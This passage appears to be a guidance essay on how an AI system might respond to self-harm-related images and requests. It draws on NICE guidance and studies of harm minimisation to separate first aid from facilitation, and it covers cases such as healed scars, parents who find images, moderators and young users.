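Clinicians give this sort of advice fairly often. Haris, Pitman and colleagues (2022), in *Harm minimisation for self-harm*, surveyed 90 British clinicians, of whom 76 had recommended some form of harm minimisation. Of those 76, 54% had taught basic wound care. Fewer had given either of two types of advice on making self-harm less dangerous (28% and 14%). The researchers recruited partly through Twitter with adverts that mentioned harm minimisation, so clinicians who favour it were probably more likely to respond.

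Clinicians who held back often feared that they would seem to condone self-harm. One GP described some of the techniques as "legitimising the harming process". Others worried that a suicidal patient could use the information to cause a worse injury. Some clinicians said they would avoid harm minimisation with children and adolescents, people at high risk of suicide, or people who wanted to stop self-harming.

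There is very little evidence on whether harm minimisation works. For *Harm minimisation for the management of self-harm* (2021), Cliffe, Pitman and colleagues searched the records of 22,736 patients of a London mental health trust who had self-harmed. Only 693 (3%) had a record of using harm minimisation, and more than 90% of those described it as helpful. But patients who tried it once and gave up may never have mentioned it to staff. About half of the recorded techniques were substitutes, so the result is weak evidence about wound care and even weaker evidence about riskier advice.

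*Walking a tightrope* (Gunnarsson and Moberg, 2025) found only seven studies of harm minimisation for self-harm, all from the UK, and no evidence that it reduces how often or how severely people injure themselves. Ward staff who had used it reported less self-harm and said patients felt more in control, but they may have been more sympathetic to it from the start. Staff who had not used it tended to fear it would make things worse. Some young people valued the control it gave them, others considered its substitutes for self-injury to be self-harm, and one thought teaching wound care would push people towards hurting themselves.

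The ethical argument is mainly about patients in hospital. According to Gunnarsson and Moberg, Sullivan argues that preventing all self-harm fails to respect a patient's autonomy, and that health professionals should sometimes allow it in a safe environment. Pickard and Pearce reply that a professional who helps a patient to self-harm may give the patient the message that they are not worth saving. Both arguments assume a professional who knows the patient and will see them again. An assistant may know only what is in one conversation, and it could give the same advice to a 13-year-old or to someone who is suicidal. So even someone who accepts Sullivan's argument has reason to want an assistant to be more cautious than a nurse.

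NICE says clinicians should consider harm minimisation only as part of continuing care aimed at recovery, after agreeing it with the patient, the wider care team and, where appropriate, the family. Mental health professionals can then discuss coping strategies, wound hygiene and possible complications. NICE makes no recommendation on safer ways to self-harm. An assistant can't meet these conditions, but refusing to explain how to clean an injury because the person has no care team would leave them worse off.

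### Where first aid ends

In practice, an answer is first aid if it would be just as useful to someone who got the same injury by accident. Information that is useful only for injuring oneself again is facilitation. The table applies this test to common requests, and its answers are judgements, not findings from trials.

| Request | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| How to clean and cover an injury | Explain, and say when to get medical help |
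| Whether an injury needs treatment | Ask about danger signs, and recommend medical care if there is any doubt |
| How to cover healed scars at work | Help as with any other question about clothes |
| How to hide a new injury from family | Ask what the person fears will happen, and help them choose someone to tell |
| How to make the next injury less dangerous | Decline, and talk about the urge and who could help |

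The test is less useful when someone asks about first aid before there is an injury. A person who asks how to treat a self-inflicted injury they don't yet have may be planning to hurt themselves, so the assistant should ask what is happening before it explains anything.

If the assistant declines the last request, the person may hurt themselves anyway, and more seriously than if they had received advice. A clinician who knows them might sometimes decide that this risk is worse than the risk of seeming to approve. An assistant has much less information and cannot check how the person used its advice, so it should leave that decision to a clinician.

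Assistants should also be careful about suggesting substitutes for self-harm. Clinicians often recommend substitutes that cause some pain, but some young people consider these self-harm. An assistant can instead suggest waiting before acting on the urge, finding a distraction that doesn't hurt, or contacting a friend.

### Healed scars and a question about clothes

Suppose someone sends a photograph of themselves in a short-sleeved dress, with healed scars visible, and asks whether the dress would suit a summer wedding. They probably want an opinion on the dress. They may also be nervous about relatives seeing the scars. The scars may be from an operation rather than self-harm.

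The assistant should answer the question. If the answer depends on whether the person wants to cover their arms, the assistant can ask, but it shouldn't assume that they do. *Critically Exploring Self‐Harm Through Lived Experience Perspectives*, a review led by people who have self-harmed, reports that some see their scars as part of their identity and life story.

The reply should leave out crisis lines and guesses about how the person got the scars. An unwanted crisis line is milder than the removals that upset people with healed scars in the Swansea survey, but it could also make someone feel that others see only their scars.

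Not mentioning the scars is a judgement call, because a person who secretly hoped to talk about them would have to raise the subject themselves. That seems better than making everyone else explain their scars before they can get advice on a dress. If the person says they haven't shown their arms in years, the assistant can ask how they feel about doing so now. If they say the urge to self-harm has come back, the assistant should respond to that before discussing the dress.

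### A recent injury and a question about care

A person sends a picture of a fresh injury and asks how to look after it. The injury could be self-inflicted, accidental or caused by somebody else. The first-aid advice is much the same in each case, so the person should not have to explain the cause before getting it.

NICE lists the severity of the injury first among the things to establish, so the assistant should first check for danger signs, such as bleeding that won't stop, and explain that it can't judge the injury reliably from a photograph. Then it can give basic first aid advice and say when to see a doctor. If the person may have swallowed something harmful, it should tell them to call emergency services straight away, even if they feel well.

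Next, the assistant should ask what happened and how the person is feeling. If they say they hurt themselves, it should also ask about suicidal thoughts, because a photograph cannot show whether they wanted to die. Asking one question at a time is probably better than covering NICE's whole list in one message, although no study has compared the two with an assistant.

The reply should not include advice on how to hide the injury or cause another. If the person is in immediate danger, getting emergency help matters more than finishing the conversation. If they say it was an accident and nothing in the conversation suggests otherwise, first aid may be all they need. If they say someone else hurt them, the assistant should ask whether they are safe where they are, and should not suggest confiding in the person who hurt them.

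The NICE committee noted that people are most likely to self-harm again within two or three days of an episode. So before the conversation ends, the assistant could ask who the person might spend time with over those days and what they could do if the urge returns.

### An ordinary picture after worrying messages

Suppose someone sends a photograph of their belongings sorted into boxes and asks for help writing labels with friends' names. They might be moving abroad. But if they said an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without them, they might be preparing for suicide.

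The assistant should ask about the earlier message before it helps with the labels. It could say that the boxes reminded it of what the user had said, and ask whether they are thinking about suicide. This follows NHS England's advice to look for warning signs and talk about suicide openly. Asking first is based on the judgement that missing a suicide plan would be far worse than briefly delaying someone who is moving house. In the test failures described earlier, models often recognised what was in a picture but not why it mattered.

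The assistant should not treat a single "I'm fine" as conclusive if the rest of the conversation suggests otherwise. A moving date and a new address would be more reassuring, especially if the person had mentioned them before. If they confirm that they are thinking about suicide, the assistant should stop using the labels, encourage them to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and ask whether someone can be with them now. It should also encourage them to put distance between themselves and anything they might use, perhaps by asking someone to take it away. It should not discuss how dangerous any method is.

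Without the earlier message, the assistant would have reason only to help with the labels. If it treated every box of possessions as a warning sign, it would alarm many people who were moving house.

### A parent or friend who has found an image

A mother finds a picture of an injury on her son's phone and sends it to an assistant, asking what it means. The picture may show her son, or he may have saved it from the internet or received it from a friend. The assistant can't tell which from the picture, so it should not give her a definite answer.

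The assistant should first ask whether he is safe now and whether he might have an injury that needs treatment. If there is no emergency, it can help her plan what to say. The NICE committee noted that carers often urgently want information from professionals when they discover self-harm. NICE recommends telling families about the emotional impact, how to recognise signs of further self-harm and what to do if it happens again.

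Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014), in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for non-suicidal self-injury*, offer more specific advice. They asked 28 professionals and 33 people with experience of self-injury to rate possible ways for friends and family to help. Both groups wanted the helper to respond calmly and with empathy. The resulting guidelines also advise against promising to keep the self-injury secret, advice that 96% of the professionals and 77% of the others endorsed. But 90% of those with experience wanted the person who self-injures to keep as much control as possible over seeking help, compared with 65% of the professionals.

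The assistant could therefore suggest that the mother talk to her son privately, say that she is worried and ask how he has been, instead of confronting him with the picture. She should not try to shame him into stopping. The women interviewed by Rheinberger and colleagues said that when relatives did this, they became less likely to ask for help again.

The assistant should not help her search the rest of his phone in secret or advise her to send the picture to other relatives. This judgement is based on protecting his privacy and trust, which an immediate danger could outweigh. If she seems more interested in punishing him than helping him, the assistant should discuss the likely effect of punishment and suggest involving a doctor or school counsellor.

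The reply changes if the sender is a 14-year-old who has found a friend's picture. A child should not be responsible for keeping another child safe, so the assistant should help the sender tell a trusted adult, even if the friend asked them not to. It should also ask how the sender is coping. NICE advises schools to consider the effect of a student's self-harm on close friends, and some of the young people in Lavis and Winter's study felt overwhelmed by supporting others.

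### A moderator or clinician who needs an image classified

When a moderator asks whether a picture breaks a platform's rules, the assistant should check which rules apply and whether there is a caption, then give a label, its reasons and how certain it is. On Instagram, for example, a recent injury and a healed scar lead to different decisions. If the picture alone isn't enough to decide, the assistant should say so instead of guessing why someone posted it. It can also describe the picture in neutral words so that the moderator doesn't have to look at it immediately.

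A clinician might instead want help writing a note or comparing an injury with an earlier photograph. The assistant can describe visible changes but should not use them to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, since NICE advises against using risk scales for such predictions. NICE also recommends that a mental health professional talk to the person about the reasons for each episode, and a picture shows very little about those reasons.

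In an ordinary chat, someone who says they are a moderator might really want the assistant to rank their own injury. A simple label such as "recent injury" would do little harm in either case, so the assistant can give it without asking for proof of their job. It should be more reluctant to rank severity unless a company has set it up for moderation or clinical work. If the sender says the picture is of their own body, the assistant should treat it as a disclosure, even if they do work as a moderator or nurse.

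NICE recommends that staff who work with self-harm have regular supervision that takes account of how it affects them. The guideline doesn't cover moderators, but the reasoning applies to them too. An assistant that labels most of the pictures could reduce how many moderators have to see, although the difficult ones would still reach them.

### Whether to describe an injury

Describing an injury can invite the comparisons that viewers reported in the studies of self-harm images. A kind remark, such as "at least it's only minor", can sound dismissive. *Accessing psychological therapies following self-harm* quotes a patient who feared that people would not take her seriously because her injuries were not severe enough and she had not been to hospital. Calling an injury severe could also be harmful if the person takes it as confirmation that they are unwell enough to deserve help.

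In most replies, the assistant can talk about the care someone needs instead of how bad the injury looks. "A doctor should look at this today" is more useful than an adjective describing the injury, and it does not compare the person with anyone else. The assistant should add that the person deserves support whatever the injury looks like.

A blind person may need a description of their wound because they can't check for signs of infection themselves. The assistant should describe whatever affects their care and leave out the rest. This exception is a judgement, so the assistant's makers should test it with blind people who have self-harmed.

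### What to remember

Memory could save someone from explaining their self-harm again in every new chat, but it could also lead the assistant to interpret every later photograph as self-harm. NICE advises clinicians to treat each episode in its own right because a person's reasons can change. An assistant that remembers an earlier episode should therefore ask what has happened rather than assume it knows.

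The assistant should usually keep a short written note instead of the picture, and the person should be able to read, correct or delete it. A note about a recent injury could expire after a week or two, though the exact period is a guess, unless the person chooses to keep it. That would cover the days when repetition is most likely without tying the injury to their account for years.

A safety plan, which is a written list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping, and people and services to contact in a crisis, would be more useful to remember. NICE suggests that clinicians consider developing one with the person, who keeps it and decides whom to share it with. An assistant could help someone write a simple version and offer to bring it up if they later send another worrying picture. It should encourage them to review the plan with a clinician or someone they trust, because an assistant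 may not notice that a coping strategy is unsafe or that a named contact is part of the problem.

### When the sender may be a child

An assistant often has to guess a user's age from their account details or from remarks about school. If it thinks the user may be under 18, it should give the same first aid advice and attention it would give an adult, but encourage them more strongly to involve an adult. NHS England considers family involvement essential for children unless there are safeguarding concerns. Because of that exception, the assistant should ask which adult the user trusts instead of automatically suggesting a parent.

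NHS England tells practitioners to explain the limits of confidentiality early, so the assistant should also tell a young user about any alert that their messages or pictures could trigger. This may put some teenagers off, but promising secrecy and then breaking the promise would be worse.

When the person's age is uncertain, it is safer to assume that they may be a child. An adult who receives this reply gets a little more encouragement to confide in someone than they wanted. This reasoning applies only to replies, and does not justify contacting an adult's parents because software guessed their age wrongly.

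### Saying no without ending the conversation

Services may already have turned away people who self-harm. *Experiences of accessing psychological therapies for self‐harm* reports that some services would not support people who were actively self-harming, and that staff told them to manage their own safety first. An assistant that ends the chat after one dangerous question would repeat that experience.

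The assistant should refuse only the dangerous request and offer other help in the same message. If a teenager asks how to hide a new injury from her father, the assistant could reply, "I don't want to help you hide this, but I can help you work out who to tell. What are you worried he'd do?" She needs different help if she fears violence than if she fears an awkward conversation.

NICE advises against punitive responses to people who self-harm frequently, and an assistant should not become colder or threaten to suspend someone's account because they keep asking. It should also avoid repeating the same paragraph about a crisis line, because the repetition can feel like a refusal to talk. It can decline more briefly the second time and return to what the person was telling it.
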